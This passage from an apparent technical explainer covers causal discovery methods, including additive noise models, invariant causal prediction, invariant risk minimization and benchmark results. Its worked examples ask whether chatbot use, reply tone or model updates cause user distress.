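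With more than two variables, additive noise models can orient edges that PC leaves undirected. Zhang and Hyvärinen propose running independence tests first and then checking the noise only for graphs in the resulting equivalence class. In the earlier sleep example, a noise test might determine the direction of the link between chatbot use and bad sleep even if the log did not record outages. RESIT (regression with subsequent independence test), from Peters and colleagues' 2013 paper, uses the noise to find the entire causal order. It predicts each variable from all the others, places the one whose residuals depend least on the other variables last in the order, and repeats this with the remaining variables.

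### Do deployment variables qualify?

Many of the variables in deployment logs are yes/no labels, for which the basic model is nearly useless. In the earlier example of chatbots A and B, 5.0% of A's users and 1.6% of B's came to harm. Subtracting each chatbot's rate from its users' outcomes (1 for harm, 0 for no harm) leaves residuals of 0.95 or −0.05 for A and 0.984 or −0.016 for B. The residuals depend on the chatbot, so the model fails, and it fails in the other direction for the same reason. Two dependent yes/no variables can satisfy an additive noise model only if each determines the other.

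Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf extend the method to whole numbers and to values that wrap around, such as months. Their wraparound model can also handle unordered categories if each value of the cause has one favored outcome and all other outcomes are equally likely. With two chatbots and a yes/no harm label, this model fits only if the two rates of harm add up to 100%, but 5.0% and 1.6% add up to 6.6%. In simulations of 1,000 whole-number models, the method found the right direction 90% of the time, abstained in the other 10%, and never chose the wrong one, but all 1,000 had additive noise by construction. Even when the noise is additive, the real direction can be impossible to recover. If the effect in the sum example were 2X + N, X could be calculated exactly from it, so the backward residual would always be zero and both directions would pass.

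Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016), in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding Of Two Discrete Variables*, write that additive noise is "no longer so natural" for discrete data, and ask how well one could infer direction without it. They assume that nature draws the cause's distribution and the effect's response to each value of the cause independently and uniformly at random. With two yes/no variables and no confounder, the best possible rule is wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten values each, it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. On these assumptions, logging only whether a score crossed a threshold discards most of the evidence about direction. Chalupka and colleagues also show that the same rule can be wrong every time if the distributions are drawn in other ways. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data via Estimating Distance Correlations* (2018)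 offers another alternative to additive noise, which selects the direction with the smaller distance correlation, a measure of dependence.

Counts take more values, but their noise usually grows with the cause. Suppose a classifier flags each reply independently with a probability of 5%. A user who receives 10 replies will have 0.5 flags on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. For a user who receives 100 replies, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.2. Because the noise depends on the number of replies, the additive noise model fails in the forward direction, even though the number of replies does cause the number of flags.

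Ratings on a bounded scale have a similar problem. On a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, someone whose expected score is close to 0 can score far above it but only slightly below it, while someone whose expected score is near the middle can score well above or below it. The noise is therefore skewed at the ends of the scale and roughly symmetric in the middle.

Chatbot usage tends to be heavy-tailed, with a few people accounting for much of the total. This gives LiNGAM the non-Gaussian data it needs, but LiNGAM also assumes additive noise, and heavy users fluctuate more than light ones. If one person averages 10 messages a day and ranges from 5 to 20, another who averages 200 may range from 100 to 400. The noise multiplies usage instead of adding to it. Taking logarithms makes the noise additive, so whether an additive noise model fits can depend on whether the analyst uses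 message counts or their logarithms.

Zhang and Hyvärinen address this with the post-nonlinear model, Y = g(f(X) + N), where g is any invertible function. Their procedure fits two curves at once, one to undo g and one to estimate f, so that the recovered noise is as independent of X as possible. This covers the logarithm without requiring the analyst to choose it. Peters and colleagues note in their 2013 paper that the added flexibility makes the model harder to fit. The model also can't undo a cap, which has no inverse because it gives many underlying values the same score. And if the logarithms of usage and distress are Gaussian and linearly related, the model fits in both directions, so the heavy tails on the original scale can't be used to infer direction.

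### Three explanations for one table

Suppose a survey of 400 people records whether they use a companion chatbot and how distressed they are.

| | No distress | Mild distress | Severe distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Users | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If use is coded as 0 or 1 and distress as 0, 1 or 2, this is the sum example with use as X and distress as Y, so the additive noise procedure returns use → distress. That is correct if the chatbot raises each user's distress by one level and bad luck also raises the distress of half of all people by one level.

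But the table would be the same if distress came first and the chatbot had no effect, as long as nobody without distress signed up, half of the mildly distressed did, and all of the severely distressed did. It would also be the same if the chatbot had no effect, half the people were lonely, only the lonely people signed up and all of them did, and loneliness raised distress by one level. The procedure returns use → distress in all three cases.

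Mooij and colleagues argue that a mechanism running in the opposite direction is unlikely to imitate an additive noise model, because it would need special distributions to do so. The proportions in the table are special, but signing up is a yes/no decision that may depend on how distressed someone is, and decisions of this kind can produce similar tables. If 10%, 50% and 90% of the three distress groups signed up, the model would not fit exactly in either direction. However, the residuals would still have the same spread for users and non-users, and different spreads at different levels of distress. Choosing the direction with the better fit would therefore probably still lead to the conclusion that the chatbot causes distress.

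A hidden confounder can produce a false arrow, but often the procedure abstains instead. In Shimizu and colleagues' terms, the confounder makes the noise terms of the two variables dependent, which violates the model. Both directions still pass in a linear Gaussian system, while in most other systems neither does. The procedure abstains in either case, which is the right outcome, although it doesn't reveal that a confounder is responsible. A false arrow is most likely when one variable closely tracks the hidden trait, as signing up tracks loneliness in the example, because that variable then stands in for the trait and looks like the cause.

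In simulations by Mooij and colleagues, some methods could still tell X → Y from Y → X reasonably well after a confounder was added. The researchers do not claim that these methods can tell causation from confounding, which is usually the main question when users choose their own chatbot. *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models* (Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen, 2006) extends LiNGAM to hidden confounders. According to Mooij and colleagues, linear non-Gaussian models were the only acyclic models known to be fully identifiable with hidden variables, so this approach requires effects to be linear.

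### How much noise the method tolerates

Even when every assumption holds, the noise can be too weak or too strong to reveal the causal direction. In *Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models*, Kap, Aleksandrova and Engel (2021) simulated a linear model, Y = X + N, and a cubic one, Y = X³ + N. They drew the cause and the noise from Gaussian, uniform or Laplace distributions (the last has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian) and varied the scale of the noise from 0.01 to 100 times that of the cause. For each setting, they generated 1,000 data points, used 800 to fit the curves and 200 to compare the residuals, and repeated the test 100 times. They always chose the direction that scored better, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing.

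The table gives the range of noise scales, as multiples of the cause's scale, over which HSIC could reach 90% accuracy.

| Cause and noise | Linear model | Cubic model |
|---|---|---|
| Both Gaussian | never | 0.09 to 68 |
| Gaussian cause, uniform noise | 0.60 to 4 | 0.16 to 100 |
| Both uniform | 0.18 to 6 | 0.05 to 6 |
| Both Laplace | 0.30 to 5 | 0.05 to 100 |

When there is very little noise, X and Y nearly determine each other, so both directions fit. When there is a lot, Y is almost pure noise, and 200 points are too few to show how the backward residuals depend on Y. The measure also matters. Of the 12 that Kap and colleagues compared, a few based on entropy stayed above 90% for the cubic model at every noise level, but they can only compare directions, so they can't be used to decide when to abstain.

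The cubic results are less impressive than they look. Cubing magnifies large values, so with a Laplace cause X³ varies 19 times as much as X. Laplace noise at 100 times the scale of the cause then varies only about five times as much as X³. Kap and colleagues also transformed the data to suit the cubic before fitting, whereas an analyst with a real log would not know the right curve. *The Effect of Noise Level on Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models* (Kap, 2021) reports that a second method, based on conditional variances, also fails at some noise levels. Simulations can make methods that use variances look better than they are, because in Y = X + N the effect always varies more than the cause.

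Deployment data are likely to be at the noisy end of these ranges. If chatbot use and distress have a correlation of 0.1, use accounts for 1% of the variation in distress, and the standard deviation of the noise is about ten times that of the contribution from use. At that level, HSIC did not reach 90% accuracy in any of the linear models. A larger log would make the weak dependence easier to detect, but it would also make small departures from additive noise detectable, and the test would then reject both causal directions.

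## Invariance across model versions and settings

The methods so far look for causal direction within a single dataset. When a company updates its chatbot, comparing data from before and after the update can also reveal direction. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the principle that an outcome's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. For example, if cold replies distress 4% of the calm users who receive them, that rate should stay the same whether the model gives such replies rarely or often.

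The outcome's distribution given its effects usually does change. Suppose distress makes people stay online longer, so that long sessions are a sign of distress. By Bayes' rule,

P(distress | long session) = P(long session | distress) × P(distress) / P(long session).

If an update makes distress more common, this probability rises, even though distressed people stay online exactly as long as before.

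### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned this asymmetry into a method, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It needs data from at least two environments, which are settings or periods in which some causal mechanisms differ and others stay the same. The analyst chooses an outcome and a list of candidate causes, and then:

1. tests every set of candidates, including the empty set, for whether the outcome's distribution given that set is the same in all environments;
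2. keeps the sets that pass;
3. reports only the candidates that belong to every passing set.

If S* is the set of true direct causes, Ŝ is the reported set and each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most α, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because S* is stable, so it passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, any candidate outside S* is missing from at least one passing set, namely S* itself, so ICP does not report it. The guarantee does not require faithfulness or knowledge of what changed between the environments.

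However, ICP often identifies no causes. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so ICP cannot identify any candidate as a cause. ICP also never shows that a candidate is not a cause. In the earlier example of a randomly offered model, the offer can serve as the environment. If the new model is harmless, the offer does not change the rate of harm, so the empty set passes and ICP identifies no cause, whereas PC would rule the model out as a cause. If the model is harmful and users' choice is unrelated to distress, ICP identifies the model as a cause, but this inference relies on the three-variable pattern that selection can also produce. ICP is therefore unreliable on a log that covers only users who gave feedback.

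Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods in 100 simulated settings. ICP kept its rate of false claims within the 5% limit, while every other method's rate reached at least 40% in some settings. They also tested it on yeast, treating ordinary yeast as one environment and strains with a deleted gene as the other. They checked each claimed cause against data from the strain lacking that gene, which they had kept out of the analysis. ICP made only eight checkable claims about more than 6,000 genes. Six were correct, whereas random guesses would be correct about 9% of the time. Only one or two of each other method's eight strongest claims were correct.

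### An update as two environments

Suppose a company updates its chatbot overnight and logs 10,000 conversations in the week before and 10,000 in the week after. The outcome is whether a user's next message is distressed. The candidate causes are the tone of the chatbot's last reply, whether the user was distressed earlier in the conversation, and whether the session then runs long. In this example, tone and earlier distress both cause distressed messages, and a distressed message makes a long session more likely. The update makes replies colder, especially to users who are already distressed.

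| Earlier distress | Reply tone | Conversations before | Conversations after | Distressed message, both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Warm | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2% |
| No | Cold | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4% |
| Yes | Warm | 1,500 | 500 | 20% |
| Yes | Cold | 500 | 1,500 | 30% |

The last column shows the relation that should stay stable. The rates change when the same conversations are grouped in other ways. For session length, we assume that in both weeks 60% of sessions with a distressed message run long, compared with 20% of the others.

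| Conversations grouped by | Distressed before | Distressed after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Tone (warm, cold) | 5.6%, 9.2% | 4.0%, 11.1% |
| Earlier distress (no, yes) | 2.5%, 22.5% | 3.0%, 27.5% |
| Session length (short, long) | 3.4%, 17.3% | 4.1%, 20.5% |

Session length alone fails because distress became more common, although the effect of distress on session length did not change. Pairing session length with either of the other candidates fails too. The only sets that pass are tone with earlier distress and all three candidates together. Both sets contain tone and earlier distress, so ICP returns those two, which is the correct answer.

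The set of all three passes because the update did not change the effect of distress on session length. Among previously distressed users who got a cold reply and then had a long session, the share who sent a distressed message was 56% in both weeks. If the new model also ended its replies with questions, so that 40% of sessions without a distressed message ran long instead of 20%, this share would fall to 39% after the update and the set would fail. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that adding variables that are not effects of the outcome to the full set of direct causes never breaks stability. An analyst who picks a passing set because it predicts well may therefore include variables that are not causes. Some may even be effects of the outcome, if the way they depend on it did not change between environments.

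ICP can identify every cause only if every set of variables that omits a cause fails the invariance test in the available environments. In the example, tone alone fails only because the update changed tone more for distressed users than for others. If the share of cold replies had risen from 25% to 50% for everyone, tone alone would have passed, and ICP would have reported tone but not earlier distress.

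### What makes a model update a valid environment

Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, require that the environment be neither an effect nor a direct cause of the outcome. An update that a company rolls back because distress is rising fails the first condition, since distress then determines which messages belong to which environment. An update that also gives worse advice fails the second if bad advice distresses people and the log doesn't measure advice quality. Peters and colleagues add that the split must not depend on hidden causes of the outcome, which rules out comparing versions that users choose for themselves. A forced switch on a date set in advance is a better candidate, and later studies of real updates and withdrawals rely on similar events.

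Environments can also come from observational data. To look for causes of earning a college degree, Peters and colleagues split 4,739 US pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. Distance comes before the degree, so the degree can't affect it, but they had to assume that distance had no direct influence on earning a degree. Of 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only test scores and having a father without a college degree had effects that the analysis could distinguish from zero.

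Suppose the update also replaces the classifier that labels the outcome, and the new one wrongly flags 3% of calm messages as distressed. The rate for warm replies to previously calm users then rises from 2% to 4.9%, and the true causes fail the test. A classifier that misses distress is harder to notice. If the new one misses 18% of distressed messages, the overall logged rate stays at 6.5%, so the empty set passes and the update appears to have done nothing. If the company has kept the text, running one classifier over both weeks would avoid this problem.

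An update can change who uses the model. If the share of previously distressed users rises from 20% to 30%, ICP remains valid because it allows the distribution of the candidate causes to change. The new mix even helps to expose sets that omit a true cause. But if the update attracts lonelier people, and loneliness is a cause of distress that the log doesn't record, the distress rates in the stable column change and the true causes fail the invariance test.

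Suppose tone has no effect on distress, but a hidden trait does. A fifth of users are resentful, which the log doesn't record, and 20% of them send a distressed message, compared with 2% of the others. The old model is cold to 80% of resentful users and 10% of the others, so distress follows 14% of its cold replies and 2.9% of its warm ones. An ordinary comparison would wrongly suggest that tone causes distress. The new model is cold to 30% of both groups, and distress follows 5.6% of its replies whatever their tone. Because the link between tone and distress has changed, the set containing only tone fails the invariance test. The empty set passes because the overall distress rate is 5.6% in both weeks, so ICP correctly doesn't identify tone as a cause. If tone did have an effect, the hidden trait would normally make every set fail, and ICP would miss a real cause.

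If the two weeks are similar, with the share of cold replies rising only from 25% to 26% for everyone, the overall rate of distress rises from 6.50% to 6.54%. The company would need more than seven million conversations in each week for an 80% chance of detecting this increase. With far fewer, the empty set will usually pass the invariance test.

An empty answer can therefore mean that the empty set passed or that no set did, and an analyst should check which. If no set passed, the update probably affected the outcome directly, or a hidden cause interfered. Peters and colleagues prove that when faithfulness holds and the tests make no errors, such violations can lead ICP to report an indirect cause of the outcome but not an effect of it. This protection is weaker with finite data. In simulations with 1,000 candidates and a sample size of 1,000, Patel found an average of 0.38 false causes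 per run, because the test sometimes rejected the set of true causes and accepted wrong sets.

Environments can also differ too much. If every reply after the update were cold, there would be no new warm replies to compare with the old ones. Even with some overlap, a test can reject the true causes because the candidate causes changed, not because the outcome responds to them differently. Patel tried two plausible tests, each with a nominal error rate of 5%, on simulated linear data, and they rejected the true causes 49% and 100% of the time. The test that Patel adopted had error rates of 6% to 9%. *Causal Software Engineering* (2026), a research roadmap, lists identification methods that stay valid across software releases as future work.

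### Hidden causes and curved relationships

Some hidden variables don't interfere with an invariance test. If cold replies make people feel dismissed, and feeling dismissed distresses them, tone can pass the test even though nobody logs the feeling. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, prove that the relation between cause and outcome remains stable when a step between them is hidden. With a hidden confounder, the relation is stable only in a weaker sense. The effect of the cause and the distribution of the remaining noise stay the same, but the noise is no longer independent of the cause. They identify causes in that case with instrumental variables, which affect the candidate causes but have no direct effect on the outcome.

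A linear example shows how a change of environment can remove confounding. Let X be the coldness of replies, on a continuous scale, and Y a distress score, with Y = bX + noise. If a hidden trait affects both X and the noise, it adds some amount c to their covariance:

cov(X, Y) = b·var(X) + c.

Suppose an update adds random variation to coldness, unrelated to the trait, that raises var(X) from 1 to 3 and cov(X, Y) from 0.9 to 1.5. Since c is the same in both periods, subtraction gives b = (1.5 − 0.9) / (3 − 1) = 0.3. Ordinary regression would estimate b as 0.9 before the update and 0.5 after it. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes Causal Dantzig, a method that uses stable quantities of this kind to estimate causal effects. BackShift applies a similar subtraction to a whole network of variables, according to *Causal Discovery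 beyond Conditional Independence* (2026). Both methods need the update to shift X without changing how X responds to its other causes. If a new model responded differently to resentful users, c would change and the subtraction would give the wrong answer.

If a company has data from ten updates and believes that at most one of them altered the outcome's mechanism, as a changed classifier would, it can accept any set of predictors whose relationship to the outcome is stable across at least nine. Peters and colleagues propose this relaxation for cases where nobody knows which environment is faulty. It doesn't work with only two environments, because dropping one leaves nothing to compare.

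ICP's guarantee can fail when relationships are curved but the test assumes they are linear. Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct a case in which a cause has a curved effect on the outcome, and both affect a third variable. With unlimited data, the only set that passes a linear test contains the cause and the third variable, so ICP wrongly identifies an effect as a cause. Of the more flexible tests they compared, a fairly reliable one fits a curve to the pooled data and then checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. However, detecting causes became difficult when there were more than two. The chatbot example avoids this problem because its candidates are all yes/no variables, so an analyst can compare the rates directly without fitting a curve.

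Invariance tests can also fail to identify which of several closely related candidates is a cause. Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for causes of national fertility rates, using continents as environments. Three sets of variables passed the test, but no variable was in all three, so ICP reported nothing. But each set contained infant mortality or under-five mortality, so they could conclude that at least one of these was a cause. Similarly, if cold replies also tend to be short, a log may support the claim that tone or length causes distress without showing which.

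ICP looks for the causes of one outcome at a time. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two additional environments can be enough to identify a whole causal graph if they vary every variable sufficiently. An update that changes only the chatbot's tone would not meet this condition.

### Invariant risk minimization

ICP needs a list of candidates, but a chat log consists mostly of text. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed learning the stable features directly from raw data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a representation φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rₑ is the prediction error in environment e, the aim is to

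minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on φ in every environment.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, repeats an example from the 2019 paper. A cause X₁ has standard deviation e, which varies between environments. The outcome is Y = X₁ + noise with the same standard deviation, and an effect is X₂ = Y + noise with standard deviation 1. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ has slope 1 in every environment, but the slope from X₂ is e²/(e² + ½), which is 0.67 when e = 1 and 0.95 when e = 3. Ordinary training would use both variables, because that minimizes training error. IRM is meant to keep only X₁. ICP would reject even X₁ here, because the noise in Y differs between environments, whereas IRM with squared error requires only that the average outcome for given features stay the same.

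The full problem is too hard to solve directly, so the 2019 paper introduced an approximation, IRMv1, which fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty, (dRₑ(w·φ)/dw)² at w = 1, for each environment. The penalty is zero when slightly scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the error. This is much less demanding than requiring that no other classifier do better. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that because of this weaker condition, IRMv1 can fail on very simple problems and generalize worse than ordinary training. They also found IRM extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

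Other failures concern the objective itself. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a predictor using only unstable features can satisfy the IRM constraint and have lower training error than the best stable predictor, so IRM would select it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared methods under equal conditions and found that none beat ordinary training by a significant margin. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 candidates and four true causes, a linear version of IRMv1 selected four variables, all of them wrong, while linear ICP identified no false causes at the largest sample size. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited. The reasons include that a single label per example carries too little information and that there is no general recipe for choosing environments.

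In later work, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) look for features whose average given the label, rather than the label's average given the features, stays the same across environments. They prove that this criterion yields stable predictors in general linear problems with enough environments, and their method clearly outperformed IRMv1 on images.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained text classifiers on data with a planted shortcut, such as an inserted word that matched the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When they reversed the shortcut in the test data, IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data that resembled the training set. But the researchers had built the environments so that the shortcut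 varied. An earlier study that used naturally occurring genres of text as environments found little benefit. Two weeks of chat logs are more like those genres, because nobody designed the update to vary the misleading signals.

Even when IRM finds stable features, they need not be causes. In one task, Grunenwald and colleagues predicted a film's genre from its plot description, treating the genre as the cause of the wording. IRM still worked because they kept the genre proportions equal across environments. An IRM model that predicts distress from a chat log could likewise rely on words that distressed people use, and its accuracy across model versions would not show that anything in the conversation caused the distress.

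## How causal discovery methods score when the true answer is known

The guarantees in the last three sections depend on assumptions that an analyst usually can't check. So researchers also test causal discovery methods, which infer causal graphs from data, on systems whose graphs they already know, and count the mistakes. Simulations can supply any number of such systems, but whoever designs a simulation also decides how causes produce effects, and those decisions can reveal the correct graph.

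### Simulations and the variance shortcut

A typical simulation draws a random graph without cycles, gives each arrow a random strength, and computes each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that variance tends to grow from cause to effect in such data (a DAG is a directed acyclic graph). If A has no causes of its own and B = wA + N, then

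var(B) = w²·var(A) + var(N).

When A causes B with strength w in a linear simulation, the variance of B is w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of B's own noise. Simulations commonly draw w between 0.5 and 2, with either sign. Two-thirds of these strengths are larger than 1 in size, which guarantees that B varies more than A. For most of the weaker strengths, the noise is enough to raise B's variance above A's. With typical noise levels, the effect varies more than the cause in over 93% of such pairs. Variance also grows along longer paths. In a chain A → B → C where both strengths and all noise variances equal 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3.

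Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. At 1, sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and at 0.5, variance doesn't indicate the order. In their simulated linear systems of 50 variables, average varsortability ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 across types of graph and noise, and the lowest value for any single graph was 0.94. Averages for nonlinear systems ranged from 0.71 to 0.97.

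The paper introduces a deliberately simple baseline to test how much this could explain. The baseline sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it, and drops the weak predictors. On 50-variable graphs, it did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that adjust all the arrows of a graph at once.

NOTEARS benefits from the variance pattern because it looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error. In the chain above, the arrow A → B leaves an error of 1 for A, which nothing predicts, and 1 for B, for a total of 2. The reverse arrow leaves 2 for B and 0.5 for A, for a total of 2.5. With two variables, the arrow from lower variance to higher always gives the smaller total. In a simulation this is usually the causal direction, but in real data it can depend on the choice of units. Suppose daily chatbot use has a standard deviation of one hour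 and depression scores have a standard deviation of five points. Minimizing squared error then selects the arrow from chatbot use to depression. If the log records use in minutes instead, its standard deviation is 60, and minimizing squared error selects the arrow from depression to chatbot use.

Dividing every variable by its standard deviation removes this clue, because every variance then equals 1. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled their data, the simple baseline did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS's performance fell from excellent to poor. PC and DirectLiNGAM, a later version of LiNGAM, do not use the scale of the data, so rescaling should not affect them.

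Another clue to causal direction remains after rescaling. In the same chain, the correlation between A and B is 0.71 and the correlation between B and C is 0.82, because variables further down the chain get a larger share of their variance from the variables before them. An analyst can therefore guess the direction by assuming that correlations strengthen from cause to effect. This guess was right for 73% of rescaled chains with three variables and 97% of those with ten, even though a chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent. When the link strengths were between 0.1 and 0.9, accuracy fell to about 56%. The clue exists because the simulation draws every strength independently from the same range, and there is no reason to expect this of the links between a chatbot's replies, its users' moods and their sleep.

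### Real data with a known graph

Real data do not have this problem, but researchers rarely know the true graph behind them. Mooij and colleagues assembled the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. They chose pairs, such as altitude and temperature, whose causal direction is clear from background knowledge.

The accuracy reported earlier for additive noise models was 63%, plus or minus 10 percentage points, and guessing would score 50%. Their AUC was 0.74 ± 0.05. The AUC is the chance that the method scores a random pair in which X is the cause above a random pair in which Y is the cause, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores therefore seem to contain some information about direction. However, pairs from the same dataset are not independent evidence. The result also looks somewhat better than it is because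 this method was one of the best of several the researchers tried. They write that statistically significant conclusions would need more data.

Recovering a whole graph is harder. A standard test is the Sachs dataset, which contains measurements of 11 signaling molecules in human cells and has a published graph of 17 arrows. Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of 0.57 in 853 of its observations, so sorting the variables by variance gives little information about their causal order. Most of the algorithms they tried did about as well as ordering the variables at random or drawing no arrows.

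In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and a smaller set of real ones. Of the simulated systems, 1,000 have anonymous variables, 100 imitate everyday processes, and 100 contain scientific formulas. One everyday system links an official monitor's wildfire smoke readings to a public alert, then to people's decisions to stay indoors, and then to respiratory symptoms. The main score, F1, combines the share of a method's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds. A perfect graph scores 1.

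On the anonymous systems, PC scored 0.31 and LiNGAM scored 0.21. A control that puts the variables in random order and runs regressions scored 0.28, but its graphs needed about twice as many corrections as those from PC and LiNGAM. FoundCause had the highest scores. It is one of several neural networks trained on many datasets, mostly simulated, whose graphs are known. These networks can predict the graph for a new dataset without running a new search.

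The real data were 13 tabular datasets with published causal graphs. They included the Sachs data, measurements of abalone and concrete, performance metrics from a cloud application, and two Causal Chambers, which are laboratory devices in which experimenters can set variables directly. None of the datasets records people using an AI system. The table shows F1 scores without interventions for FoundCause and for the pretrained networks that ranked highest on real data.

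| Method | Anonymous simulations | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The ranking on anonymous simulations is exactly reversed on real data. Li and colleagues tested whether this could be because FoundCause had trained on systems much like the simulated ones. They compared its results on the kinds of graph, mechanism and noise that its developers list as training material with its results on kinds they don't list. FoundCause beat a group of four older methods by about 60% on both, so it could handle unfamiliar simulations, but this ability did not carry over to real tables.

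The comparison covers only thirteen tables, and each method's scores vary widely between them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) caution in *TabCausal* that nobody has independently verified the published graphs, so a method may lose points for an arrow that exists but that the experts left out. They also introduced one of the competing methods, so they have an interest in its score, though it does not rank first in any column of their results table.

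More data helped little beyond about 1,000 samples. On simulated systems with 30 variables, FoundCause scored 0.43 with 100 samples, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000, and two other pretrained networks did worse with 10,000 samples than with 1,000 or 2,000. Hidden common causes hurt several methods. In some simulated systems, variables with no causes in the graph were correlated because they shared an unrecorded factor. GIES, which searches for the graph with the best statistical fit, fell from 0.49 when such variables were independent to 0.37 when they were correlated. FoundCause fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

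### Company filings

Records of a commercial AI service have features that most of these benchmarks lack. Model updates are rare events with known dates, several changes often arrive together, and a few heavy users account for much of the activity. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, studied financial data with the same features. They followed 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters and recorded 71 types of corporate action, such as plans to close part of a business, and 11 items from financial statements, such as revenue and net income.

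Three annotators, who did not see the financial data, judged whether an accounting mechanism directly links each action to each item. They labeled 222 pairs as direct, 429 as not direct, and 130 as uncertain. The researchers left out the uncertain pairs and scored each method by AUC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a direct pair above one that is not direct.

| Comparison | Causal discovery methods | Pairwise cross-correlation |
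|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same action | 0.53 to 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Pairs with the same financial item | at most 0.58 | 0.64 |

Cross-correlation only measures how closely an action tracks later values of an item and does not separate causes from other associations. It still did better than every discovery method, even though the researchers had used the annotators' labels to choose the best settings for each of those methods. Two methods were too slow to run without restrictions, which may have lowered their scores.

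The 0.82 for cross-correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some financial items have direct links to many actions and others to almost none. Scoring each pair by how often the annotators linked its item to other actions, without using any financial data, gives 0.86. Comparing only pairs that share an item removes the effect of these differences between items and lowers cross-correlation's score to 0.64.

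Jonnalagedda and colleagues also investigated why the methods did badly. They added artificial effects of known size to the real data and counted how often a simple comparison of companies with and without an action detected them. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation 80% of the time required about 752 occurrences of an action. Forty of the 71 actions were rarer than that, and they accounted for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. Extreme values also made detection harder, since the top 1% of rows contributed between 27% and 76% of each item's sum of squares, even after the researchers trimmed the largest values.

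Companies also often took several actions in the same quarter. For the median action, 89% of occurrences fell in a quarter when the same company took another action. If two actions always occur together, no method can separate their effects. Anyone reading a company's logs faces the same difficulty if the company launched a new model, a voice feature and a price cut in the same week.

Using the known graph made the results worse for items such as income, which measure a flow over the quarter. The simple comparison had an AUC of 0.65, but adjusting for all the other causes that the annotators had identified lowered it to 0.53. Adjustment should have removed only the other associations, but most of them survived and many of the direct effects shrank. Some of the surviving associations may be real effects that the annotators missed. All three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs,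 and their labels are judgments of plausibility, not experimental results.

### Game logs and checks on the estimated effect

An investigator may not need the whole graph to be right. Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry*, judge a discovered graph by the effect estimate it yields. They used telemetry, an automatic record of what users do, from an online role-playing game to study whether fighting other players during the first day makes people more likely to return the next day.

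Of the 1,280 paying players analyzed, 263 fought other players on the first day. Of these, 89% came back the next day, compared with 65% of the rest. But this is another case of user selection, because the fighters were already more committed before their first fight. They had played an average of 5.3 sessions, compared with 3.5 for the others, and 73% had connected a cryptocurrency wallet to the game, compared with 42%.

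The researchers ran several discovery algorithms and kept a graph only if it implied a set of variables they could adjust for to identify the effect, and if players with similar values of those variables included both fighters and non-fighters. They applied this screen only to algorithms that assume no hidden confounders and return fully directed graphs. They reported the results of FCI and its relatives separately.

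The results depended on how much background knowledge the researchers gave the algorithms. With almost none, 10 of 21 runs passed, but only because their graphs showed no causes of fighting, which implied that no adjustment was needed. Those runs therefore returned the raw gap of 24 points. With slightly more background knowledge, no run passed. With a fuller set of rules, such as a ban on arrows from the next day's return to earlier behavior, all 21 runs passed and estimated an effect of 14 to 17 points.

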